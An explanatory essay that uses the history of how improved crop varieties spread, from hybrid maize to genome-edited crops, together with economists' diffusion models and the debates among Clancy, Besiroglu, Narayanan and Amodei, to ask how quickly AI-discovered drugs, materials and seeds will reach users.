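# What the Slow Global Spread of Improved Crop Varieties Predicts for AI-Discovered Innovations

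## How a new seed reaches farmers, and why it is compared with AI discoveries

An improved variety is a crop bred to be higher-yielding, more resistant or more nutritious than what farmers grew before. Farmers have adopted such varieties on a large scale since the 1930s, and economists know a good deal about how this happened, partly because agricultural agencies publish the planted area of major crops each year. Some varieties covered a region within a decade. Others have been on sale for thirty years, but most governments still don't let farmers plant them. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to find new medicines, materials, seeds and software fixes, which can't improve anyone's health or income until people use them.

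*Understanding Technology Diffusion in the Agricultural Sector* (Falck-Zepeda, 2026) distinguishes adoption, one farmer's decision to use a new technology, from diffusion, the technology's spread through a region or population. Economists call seed a divisible technology because a farmer can try a new variety on one corner of a field, unlike a tractor, which a farm either has or does not. Researchers therefore often measure a variety's spread by the share of the crop's area planted with it.

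### From the laboratory to the field

Maize that makes its own insecticide illustrates the stages. In a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (hence the name Bt maize), researchers find a gene for a protein that kills stalk-boring caterpillars, and they insert the gene into maize cells. A plant grown from those cells shows that the idea works, but it is of little use yet to a farmer in Kenya or Argentina, whose maize has to suit the local soil, season length and diseases.

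The next step is local adaptation, the breeding and testing that make an invention work in a particular place. *Technology diffusion in agriculture*, a chapter from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the process. Breeders combine the new trait with varieties that already perform well in the area, then run field trials there to check that the trait stays stable and yields hold up. They then apply to the country's regulator, who judges whether the crop is safe for people to eat and for the environment. Each country decides separately, and a government may allow imports of the grain but forbid its own farmers to grow it; WIPO counts more approvals for import than for cultivation. Conventionally bred varieties skip this safety review, though many countries test and register them before sale.

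Most candidate genetic traits never reach the market. WIPO cites a count by Graff, Zilberman and Bennett in which only five of 560 did. A successful trait takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to authorization.

Even then, there may be only a few sacks of the new seed. Seed companies or public farms have to multiply it over several seasons and get it to farms, at a cost that varies a great deal from place to place. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, an economics dissertation at the University of Chicago, found that salesmen calling on each farmer sold almost 90 percent of the hybrid maize seed in the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the American Midwest. In the South, where maize plots were small and farms isolated, that method cost too much, and farmers had to go to a store for their seed. Falck-Zepeda distinguishes technology development, which produces a working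 technology, from commercial development, which gets it to users through a market and is usually done by private firms.

Farmers then have to want the seed, and WIPO states that approval does not guarantee adoption. Price matters, as does whether fertilizer and other inputs are available. Farmers tend to plant only a small area at first. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, observed that almost no farmer in Iowa planted an entire maize crop with hybrids on the first try.

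After a variety has spread, breeders keep producing better ones and farmers switch again. Agricultural economists call this variety replacement. Pioneer Hi-Bred, the first company to deal only in hybrid maize seed, had no hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931.

### Four kinds of improved crop

Hybrid maize is the oldest of the four. To make it, a breeder pollinates maize plants with their own pollen for four years or more and discards the poor lines. The surviving inbred lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated ones restores the vigor, and some crosses beat the old varieties by 15 to 20 percent. George Shull proposed the method in 1908, and Edward East reached similar conclusions independently. It was impractical at first because the seed had to grow on one of the feeble parents, which made it scarce, expensive and the wrong size for planting machines. Donald Jones, at the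 Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this in 1918 by crossing two crosses, so that the seed grew on a vigorous plant. This became known as the double cross. Henry A. Wallace, who wrote for the farm press, predicted in 1925 that the revolution in maize would come "within 10 or 15 years" and founded Pioneer a year later. His prediction held in Iowa, where hybrids grew from 6 percent of the maize area in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940.

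The first high-yielding varieties (HYVs) of the Green Revolution were short-stemmed wheat and rice. Breeders supported by the Rockefeller Foundation, most famously Norman Borlaug, used conventional crossing to bring dwarfing traits into both crops, so the plants grew less straw and more grain. *The uptake of new crop science* (Paarlberg, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) reports that yields per hectare could double if the crop had enough water and fertilizer. Irrigated parts of Asia could meet that condition, but much of Africa could not. India began planting the new seeds in 1965, and a year later the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines gave its rice variety IR-8 to Filipino farmers for free. None of these seeds were patented.

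GM crops, which carry a gene that scientists inserted in the laboratory, reached American farmers in the mid-1990s. The early successes were Monsanto's soybeans, which survive the company's weedkiller Roundup, and insect-resistant maize and cotton. Corporate laboratories developed and patented these crops, and Monsanto's contracts forbade farmers to save seed for replanting. Farmers adopted the seeds quickly where they were legal, and some in Brazil and India planted smuggled seeds before they were legal. Most other countries did not let farmers grow GM crops. Paarlberg and colleagues note that in 2019 the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada still had 84 percent of the world's GM area, nearly all of it in soybeans, maize, cotton and canola.

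A genome-edited crop has a change at a chosen point in its own DNA, often with no foreign gene left in it. Scientists mastered the technique in 2012 with CRISPR-Cas9. Two groups, one around Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier and the other around Feng Zhang, have since fought over the patents. Few genome-edited crops are on the market. American farmers have grown a soybean edited with an older tool to produce better oil, and since 2020 Japan has allowed the sale of a tomato rich in a compound that may help lower blood pressure. Falck-Zepeda reports that maize edited to resist the disease maize lethal necrosis is close to release in Kenya. A ban on edited crops is hard to enforce because laboratories struggle to detect an edit that ordinary breeding or a chance mutation could also have produced.

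### The diffusion curve

Griliches wanted to know why farmers in Iowa had switched to hybrids so much earlier and faster than farmers in Alabama. He plotted the hybrid share of the maize area for 31 states and 132 smaller districts and found nearly the same S shape everywhere: a slow start, a steep middle and a leveling off. A formula with three constants, the logistic curve, fitted almost all of them closely:

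share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and it may be well short of 100 percent. The constant b sets how fast adoption spreads, and the constant a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. In any year the share grows at the rate b × share × (K − share) / K, so growth depends on how many have already adopted and how much room remains below the ceiling. Growth is fastest when the share is half of K.

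Rearranging the formula gives ln(share / (K − share)) = a + bt, which shows how long the spread takes. The fraction inside the logarithm is 1/9 when the share is at 10 percent of its ceiling, K, and 9 when it is at 90 percent. Between those points, the logarithm rises from −ln 9 to ln 9, an increase of ln 81, or about 4.4. Since it rises by b every year, the spread from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b, years. This time does not depend on K, so a technology can approach its ceiling quickly and still leave most people without it if the ceiling is low.

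Iowa's figures can be used to check the formula. Counting time from 1940, Griliches estimated K = 1 and b = 1.02, and his date for the start of the spread implies an a of about 2.2. With these values, the formula gives 90 percent for 1940, which matches the crop statistics, and 4.3 years for the rise from 10 to 90 percent. In Tennessee, where b was 0.34 and the ceiling was 80 percent, the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling took about 13 years.

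The method was useful to economists because Griliches tied each constant to a different set of people. He dated the start of the spread in each area to the year when hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling there, and explained it by supply. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit, and public experiment stations in some states did far more of the early breeding than in others. The speed depended on how quickly farmers accepted the seed, and the ceiling on how many of them would gain from it in the long run. No satisfactory hybrid existed for Southern farmers before the middle of the 1940s, so their late start did not show that they were slow to accept the seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, and because the growing season changes with latitude, a hybrid from Iowa was more likely to do well to the east or west than to the south.

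Later studies that compare countries use two related measures. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given place. Intensity of use is how widely people there use the technology after it arrives, which reflects both how fast its use spreads and the level at which it stops spreading.

The curve has limits as a forecasting tool. Griliches called it a "summary device" and wanted readers to treat it in the same spirit as an average. He warned that ceilings move when better hybrids arrive or the market for maize improves. He later remarked that time in the curve is essentially exogenous, so the curve shows the share rising over the years but doesn't explain why. He also excluded all observations below 5 percent of the ceiling because they were liable to very large percentage errors. For an innovation that has only just begun to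 spread, as most AI discoveries have, those early observations are the only ones available. The curve for hybrids also counts any hybrid, old or new, so a district at 100 percent may still be far behind in replacing old hybrids with newer ones.

### AI tools and AI discoveries

Griliches described hybrid maize as "an invention of a method of inventing." Breeders had to apply the method, the double cross, afresh in each locality to get a seed worth planting. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) apply the phrase to machine learning and compare it with hybrid maize. Their example is Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a biological target, first for drugs and then for pesticides. They note that Atomwise had not yet brought a drug to market. They argue that such a method can matter much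 more to the economy than any single product, because it changes how people search for products in many fields at once.

They compare two research methods. Asking whether AI-discovered drugs or materials will reach users at the pace of seeds extrapolates from that comparison, and it requires separating the spread of a tool or method from the spread of what it produces, which everyday talk of "AI diffusion" blurs. The double cross spread among breeders, while the hybrids spread among farmers on a very different timetable. Jones published the method in 1918, and hybrid planting in Alabama reached a tenth of its ceiling around 1948. Similarly, an AI system spreads among researchers, firms and households, while an AI-discovered innovation (a new product, design or method that an AI system found wholly or largely) spreads among patients, manufacturers or farmers.

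Much of the current evidence concerns AI tools rather than AI discoveries. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, observes that the latest models reach poor countries quickly but that their use in productive work lags. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) names gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions as the obstacles. Those gaps don't necessarily hold back a discovery in the same way. A farmer with no electricity can plant a seed that an AI system designed on another continent. But a hospital where every doctor uses an AI assistant still has to wait for clinical trials before it can prescribe an AI-discovered drug. Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but somebody still has to install it.

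### Explosive growth and the question

The speed of spread matters most to people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. *The Great Inflection* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a debate between an economist and an AI researcher, defines explosive growth as annual growth at least ten times the rate of the past century, for a decade or more. Output per person grew by roughly 2 percent a year in the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20 percent. Ten years at that rate would equal some 90 years of growth at the old one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review, also considers a tenfold acceleration, but *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the phrase for growth in world output above 30 percent a year, so its meaning varies between forecasts.

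A discovery raises output only where people use it. In the debate, Clancy counts manufacturing and distributing new inventions among the tasks that technological progress requires. If machines speed up the other tasks, slow manufacturing and distribution will still limit overall progress.

The seed record could predict delay for AI discoveries, partial use, or neither. Delay would mean that adoption starts later or spreads more slowly. The gains would still arrive in full, but perhaps too late to produce a decade of 20 percent growth. Partial use would mean that adoption levels off at a low ceiling, and some of the gains would never arrive unless something raised it. The record would predict neither outcome if the obstacles that held seeds back, such as having to breed new varieties for each region and win over each government, hardly apply to a molecule or a software patch, or if AI can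 do much of that work too.

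## The view that AI discoveries will spread as slowly as past inventions

People who expect delay usually start from the growth statistics. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, and none of the three visibly changed that rate. Matt Clancy, the economist in the 2023 debate on explosive growth, thinks AI will very likely raise the rate but doubts it will raise it tenfold.

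The debate concerned AI systems that can do most or all of what people now do, including running companies and designing experiments. Even with such systems, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, mostly near the low end of the definition. He repeated the figure in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, and said that growth of 5 percent a year would already amaze him. He had also reexamined the Industrial Revolution, which optimists cite as proof that growth can jump. By his reading of the historical estimates, growth had already reached Industrial Revolution rates about a third of the time between 1200 and 1600 before falling back. By contrast, growth of 20 percent a year is very rare today, so he thinks explosive growth would be a bigger break with experience than the Industrial Revolution was.

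### A long list of small obstacles

Clancy argues that "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow the rate at which AI takes over work, and he lists dozens of them in Clancy and Besiroglu. Most jobs involve doing something in the physical world, so someone has to develop and build robots to do it. Many jobs leave no written record to train on, and a robot might have to learn them at the speed of a human apprentice. Crops take a season to grow and diseases take years to progress, however intelligent the researcher is. New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and doctors, plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. Some intelligence also goes into contests that add nothing overall. If two rival advertisers, or two companies fighting over a patent, both buy better AI, their gains may cancel out.

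He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth. Different obstacles affect different industries, and he expects a few industries to have hardly any. Those industries may progress explosively, but their products then become cheap, and the industries shrink as a share of the economy unless people want vastly more of what they make. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* gives the example of online video, which succeeded completely but contributed little to growth. Clancy adds that richer people spend more on things machines can't supply. For example, Taylor Swift's fans can stream every song but still pay a great deal to see her in person.

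AI-discovered innovations would run into many of these obstacles, especially the trials, the approvals and the seasons. Clancy uses a model to infer the obstacles' combined size from the steadiness of past growth, but he does not measure any of them.

### Why one slow task holds back the rest

The model comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In Clancy's description of the model, inventing something takes a very large number of tasks, from working out the theory to manufacturing the product and getting it to customers, and nobody can skip any of them.

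Now let machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks sit idle, progress doesn't speed up at all, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. If they retrain, each remaining task has twice as many workers and takes half the time. Progress then runs at double speed, and making the machines faster still adds nothing. In symbols:

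time per advance = E × h / N

Here E is the work required if people did every task, h is the share of tasks only people can do, and N is the number of people working on them. Cutting h from 1 to 1/2 halves the time.

Over the past century, inventions have become harder, so E has risen, while machines have taken over more of the tasks, so h has fallen. If E rises by 1 percent a year and h falls by 1 percent a year, their product stays the same, and so does the time per advance. An economy growing at 2 percent a year then keeps growing at that rate, even though machines do more of the work every year.

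In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy works through a fuller version in which each step of progress takes twice as much work as the last. The number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, and machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The labor available for each remaining task therefore grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years, so the economy advances one step every 23 years. Population growth alone would deliver one step a century, so automation makes growth more than four times as fast in this example. But growth never accelerates, even after a century, when people do only a tenth of the original tasks. Until machines do every task, the pace depends on how quickly they take over the remaining ones, not on how many they already do.

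At that point progress in the model speeds up, because an economy can build robots much faster than it can raise people. In Clancy's example, each step allows ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step needs only twice the work, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year.

This argument assumes that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If researchers could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, machines that could only analyze data would be almost as good as machines that could do everything. Clancy thinks this kind of swap is impossible for a large share of the work of innovation, but he presents that as his own judgment. His best evidence is that growth stayed near 2 percent as computers improved, because faster calculation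 did not make up for the tasks computers couldn't do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who puts the computing power on an ordinary desk at roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) updates the model, which Jones invented with two others. It calls the slow tasks "weak links" and fits the model to American data since 1950. For example, suppose an economy produces amounts a and b of two tasks, and the elasticity of substitution (how well more of one makes up for less of the other) is one half. Output is then 1 / (1/a + 1/b). If a and b are both 1, output is 1/2. If b stays at 1 and a rises to infinity, output rises only to 1.

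In their simulation, growth accelerates because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary, and the pair used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic. They model tasks rather than products, so their dates don't predict how long a particular drug will take to reach patients. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to economists' emphasis on weak links.

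### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a similar forecast based on the history of technology. Their 2025 essay argues that AI will follow the path of electricity and the internet, and Narayanan presented the argument to development economists that July. In the transcript, in the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025* (2025), he divides the path into four stages. The first is invention, which for AI means more capable models. The second is innovation, when companies build products on those models. The third is early adoption, when people learn to use the products, and the last is adaptation, when firms and whole industries reorganize around them.

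Narayanan thinks progress is limited in speed at every stage. An AI assistant that can order dinner is an impressive invention, but nobody will buy it if one order in ten goes to the wrong address. Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations two or three decades ago, but companies then had to make them reliable enough to drive 100 miles, learn from those miles, and do the same for 1,000. Each tenfold increase took a couple of years. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the assembly line. He expects AI's effects to unfold over decades for the same reasons. He also doubts that a list of tasks captures a job, since much of what is hardest to automate lies at the boundaries between tasks. His doubt on this point goes further than the economists' model does.

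Early adoption figures don't change his view. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI two years after ChatGPT appeared, but that includes anyone who used it once a week for something trivial. Adoption was wide, but intensity of use and productivity gains were low.

Narayanan said in the talk that the period of rapid gains in model capabilities had mostly ended, but models have improved enormously since. This doesn't undermine his argument about users, because he held that "it doesn't matter how fast capabilities are increasing" if people change their habits no faster than before. A more serious limitation is that he was describing AI tools, and many AI discoveries would need much less adaptation. A patient who switches to a better pill doesn't have to reorganize anything, and a farmer can sow a better seed much like the old one. For products like these, his stages predict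 long delays in testing and approval and fairly short ones afterward. A new material that requires a new kind of factory would face long delays at every stage.

A later guide from the two men's project, AI as Normal Technology, is more cautious about forecasting. According to the guide, no one could predict AI's effects on society three to five years ahead even if the technology stopped improving, and technical progress is easier to predict than these effects. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen. This unpredictability is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow change as well as fast change.

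AI researchers have expected a long delay between AI gaining a capability and people using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only in 2116. These dates are rough estimates, and the second had been 2164 in the previous survey, a year earlier.

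### Countries that already have the blueprints

Clancy's most useful argument for judging AI discoveries is a thought experiment from the 80,000 Hours interview. He asks whether the United States could advance 50 years in one if 100 billion digital scientists gave it the blueprints for every technology it would otherwise invent over the next 50 years. Many countries are already in a similar position, he points out, because the technology in wide use there is about 50 years behind America's. They can buy finished products instead of working from blueprints, borrow the money abroad, and skip stages, as when a country adopts mobile phones without laying telephone lines. Still, the most successful of them, in East Asia, grew at about 10 percent a year, with perhaps a single year at 15. The rare cases of 20 percent growth are nearly always small countries that found oil or some other resource.

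Clancy concedes that the United States may be better at using new blueprints than a country that has lagged for 50 years. This weakens the argument, because whatever kept a country behind may also stop it from catching up. He responds by looking only at the best performers, which had capable governments and strong reasons to hurry, and finds that even they took decades. Rich economies have a similar problem. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, cites research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates suggesting that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. If so, many new ideas from AI might raise productivity very little.

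Clancy assumes in his model of the value of science that a scientific result takes 20 years to become a technology. He explains in the highlights of *Matt Clancy on whether science is good* that the technology then takes even longer to reach the rest of the world.

Seeds suit Clancy's case well, though he doesn't build it on them. A seed ought to be one of the easiest inventions to copy, because it is cheap, needs no new machinery, and yields many more seeds when a farmer plants it, as with wheat or rice. IR-8 was even free. If inventions like these took decades to reach most of the farmers who could have gained from them, it is hard to see why an AI-discovered battery material, which needs mines, factories and trained engineers, should spread faster.

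Improved seeds were harder to spread than they seem. Seed saved from hybrid maize loses much of its vigor, so farmers have to buy it again every year, and the high-yielding varieties depended on fertilizer and water. WIPO concludes that successful spread depends on a combination of farmers' decisions, the technology's suppliers and the surrounding conditions. Unlike crop varieties, a drug molecule or a software fix doesn't have to be redeveloped for each region. The slow spread of seeds therefore predicts slow spread for AI discoveries only to the extent that they face the same obstacles.

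### The objection that AI does research itself

The best reason to think that the past is a poor guide is that AI does research, unlike earlier inventions such as hybrid maize and the electric motor. An AI system that makes discoveries can also work on whatever is delaying their use, for example by helping to design drug trials or build robots. Besiroglu made a similar argument in the debate.

Clancy accepts that a technology which produces ideas could set off a feedback loop that earlier technologies could not, which is one reason he doesn't rule out explosive growth. But he argues that machines have been taking over research tasks for a long time. Statistical software replaced calculations by hand and search engines replaced hours in the library, yet growth held steady throughout. The incentive to remove bottlenecks isn't new either, and he said in the 80,000 Hours interview that "we don't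 instantly solve things that there is a strong incentive to solve." Wages rose throughout the twentieth century and companies spent far more on research, but growth did not pick up.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economist's blog Offsetting Behaviour, relays a shorter version of this view from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm argues that even if AI improves itself, people and institutions won't necessarily adopt it at a compounding rate.

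This reply is convincing for discoveries that have to pass through hospitals, fields and government offices, but weaker on the pace of automation. Growth stays steady in the model only because machines take over a small, constant share of the remaining tasks each year, and nothing in the model guarantees that this share will stay constant. If AI took over 90 percent of the tasks within a few years, h would fall to 0.1, and each advance would take a tenth of the time once people had moved to the remaining tasks. Clancy doubts that people could move that quickly, since a laboratory scientist doesn't easily become an entrepreneur. He may be right, but steady growth in the past doesn't prove it, because no earlier technology took over so many tasks so quickly.

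He has said he would take explosive growth more seriously if people quickly adopted AI across a wide range of industries, not only in the few with few obstacles, because his theory rests on obstacles to adoption. A weaker sign would be research teams shrinking as scientists gave their co-authors' work to AI.

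## The view that AI changes the speed of spread itself

Tamay Besiroglu, the AI researcher who debated Clancy in 2023, agrees that a century of automation did not accelerate growth. He says this is because earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and a factory that installed one often had to make expensive changes to everything around it. An AI system that could do whatever a person can do would take over many tasks at once, with far fewer changes. In Clancy and Besiroglu, he gave a 65 percent chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth, and about an 80 percent chance that someone would build it this century.

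### Workers that multiply with investment

Besiroglu starts from a theory in which growth comes from ideas and ideas come from people. Unlike a building, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can run two copies of everything, which doubles output. The extra researchers also find new ideas that both copies can use, so output more than doubles. If a richer economy then supports more people, who have more ideas, growth keeps accelerating. But human populations grow by a few percent a year at most, and Besiroglu thinks this limit probably kept growth near 2 percent in the twentieth century. "Digital workers," copies of an AI system running on chips, have no such limit because people can add more by buying more chips.

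Clancy replies that the tasks machines can't do would hold back the rest. Besiroglu answers that this argument needs a lot of such tasks, perhaps a quarter of the total or more. Even with a quarter, he expects output to rise by a factor of ten to a hundred. He gives no formula, but the weak-links model of Jones and Tonetti, with an elasticity of one half, produces a figure in his range. Suppose AI can do three-quarters of all tasks:

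output = 1 / (0.75/a + 0.25/b)

Here *a* is how much gets done of each task that AI can do, and *b* is how much gets done of each task that only people can do. Both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then makes *a* enormous, and all the workers move to the remaining quarter of the tasks. Each of those tasks now has four times as many workers, which raises *b* to 4. Output approaches 1 / (0.25/4), or 16.

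The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. A sixteenfold rise over 15 years averages about 20 percent growth a year, which counts as explosive, but over a century it averages less than 3 percent. Besiroglu therefore argues that a skeptic also has to show that automation will take about a century, and he expects it to take decades. Even over 30 years, a sixteenfold rise would fall short of explosive growth, averaging about 10 percent a year. A hundredfold rise, at the top of his range, could sustain 20 percent for 25 years.

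He adds that a persistent obstacle might only delay the acceleration. As the remaining human work becomes more expensive, investors have more to gain by automating it. Once a machine does the last task, the productivity gains that task had held back arrive all at once.

### Faster experiments and willing regulators

Many of the obstacles on Clancy's list involve waiting for a physical process, such as a crop growing, a patient healing or a rocket being tested. Besiroglu asks what would happen if a thousand times more thinking went into research. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, studying the result and trying again a year later. This would waste a lot of rockets, but an economy slowed mainly by its experiments could afford to spend heavily on them. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with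 simulations, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic.

Running experiments in parallel helps less when each step depends on the one before. The inbreeding behind the first maize hybrids took four years or more. A thousand extra breeders could have tried many more lines without finishing any sooner.

Besiroglu was less confident about regulation, which he thought had arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification. He expected the rewards from AI to be so large that people would remove the rules or find ways around them. He pointed out that the cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to stop it. He also raised the unfortunate possibility that the people who profit from AI might come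 to shape the rules because nobody would need other people's labor.

These arguments are more convincing for AI systems than for the innovations those systems discover. AI models are hard to ban because computing is cheap, but a hospital can't easily prescribe an unapproved drug in secret. Regulators also judge one drug or seed at a time. AI as a whole might multiply a country's output, but approving any one product may bring no larger gain than approving a good GM crop, which most governments have done without.

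By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had widened his estimate. He thought any probability between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable, assuming someone builds such AI. Clancy's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is still below that range.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

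Amodei bases the forecast on how discovery works in biology, where a small number of methods, perhaps one a year, account for most of the progress. The same few researchers often find these methods, and many could have been found earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that a lack of talent limits these discoveries more than a lack of money or equipment, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because biological processes in cells and animals take time and some experiments have to follow others.

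Amodei gives two reasons why approval and use need not take decades. First, clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well. Second, he argues that doctors and patients generally use a new medicine once it exists, unlike nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but ran into regulation or public fear.

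Amodei mentions agriculture only briefly. He hopes that AI will improve crops and supply chains enough to produce a second Green Revolution and help poor countries catch up. He does not discuss the shortages of water and fertilizer that kept much of Africa out of the first one.

He says he is less confident about poor countries than about the science. Corruption and weak institutions could block the benefits, and people may refuse treatments they distrust. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this won't happen by default.

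Amodei's statements in 2026 vary in how much delay they allow for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he accepted that some businesses will take years to adopt AI but wrote that such delays "merely buy us time." He argued that start-ups will help slow companies adopt it or take their customers. He also repeated that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, though only the very top of that range counts as explosive. Others go much further. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, and a post by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas about the economy doubling in the 2030s.

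In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not "infinitely fast." He thought powerful AI might take one or two years, and conceivably five, to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. Cures for every disease would still have to be manufactured and approved, and he pointed out that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio from remote parts of Africa decades after a vaccine was invented. He called polio the most difficult case rather than a typical one. But he worried less about delays in rich countries than about poor countries, because markets there often don't work well enough to deliver the cures.

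By November, Amodei sounded more certain. In a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to the transcript in Reece (2026), *Disease relics*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the timeline in his 2024 essay depended on powerful AI arriving first. The essay's goals were also more modest. For example, he expected doctors could prevent Alzheimer's but might struggle to reverse existing damage. The video is weaker evidence of what he expects than the essay, because it was meant to sell shares and the essay discusses the obstacles at length.

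Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* separates what AI can do from how much people use it. In its middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate.

### What AI could do for its own discoveries

Besiroglu's and Amodei's arguments suggest an important difference between AI and improved seeds, though neither makes the comparison. Every improved variety needed people to advise farmers, file approval papers and adapt it to other soils, and too few people were usually available. AI could do much of this work for its own discoveries.

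Hybrid seed salesmen rarely called on the small farms of the South because advice was expensive to deliver in person. An AI adviser on a phone can reach a remote farm about as cheaply as a nearby one, if there is a signal. It could tell a farmer which variety suits a particular field, or help a village doctor decide which patients should get a new drug. This should raise b, the speed at which adoption spreads along the diffusion curve once it has begun.

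But farmers who get good advice still need rain and money for seed and fertilizer. A cautious farmer may also still want to run a small trial first, which takes a full season. Amodei worries that the people with the most to gain from AI's advice may be the ones who refuse it. He expects this problem to fade, since people who object to a technology usually adopt it eventually if the choice is theirs.

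AI is already good at work like preparing approval papers. Each country decides separately on a GM crop, so a company has to prepare a new application for every market and may decide that a small country isn't worth the effort. AI could make each extra application so cheap that companies would apply everywhere at once. Adoption would then start earlier in countries that now wait for years, as long as paperwork is what delays them, but not in countries whose governments have decided against GM crops.

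Making applications easier to prepare could even lengthen the wait. Suppose an agency can review 50 products a year and AI sends it 500. After one year, it has a nine-year backlog. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) warns that AI will "jam or overload" the drug regulators unless they change. Drugs already take 7 to 8 years to pass through the American and European systems. Amodei wants regulators to accept AI's predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of some experiments, and to allow simulated control groups in trials so that researchers can recruit fewer people. The agencies could also use AI to read applications, but only governments can make that decision.

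For seeds, AI would probably make the largest difference by helping breeders redesign varieties for new places. Much of the South waited for hybrids because seed companies served more profitable areas first. If AI lowered the cost of design, breeders could work on hundreds of districts at once, including poor ones. Adoption would start earlier there. A larger share of farmers might eventually adopt too, since for some the only obstacle was that nobody had bred a variety for their conditions. Breeders would still have to grow the plants for several seasons, measure them in local soil and multiply the seed.

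A drug molecule rarely needs to be redesigned for another country, and an AI system can rewrite a software fix for a different computer and test it the same day.

AI might also help by looking for inventions that are easy to distribute. Amodei gives the example of malaria, which people can catch again after treatment. A single-dose vaccine would require far fewer visits from health workers than repeated treatment. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease might require only one or a few central actions. Breeders could likewise look for crop varieties that yield well without much fertilizer, though they may not find them.

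### Clancy's answer and the evidence since 2023

Clancy called many of Besiroglu's rebuttals "pretty speculative." He said nobody knew whether AI could learn much from parallel experiments, skip others by simulating them, or create enough wealth to change regulators' minds. He also found the political argument circular. Besiroglu expects AI's enormous power to put pressure on the rules until they break down, but if the other obstacles keep AI from becoming so powerful, that pressure never builds.

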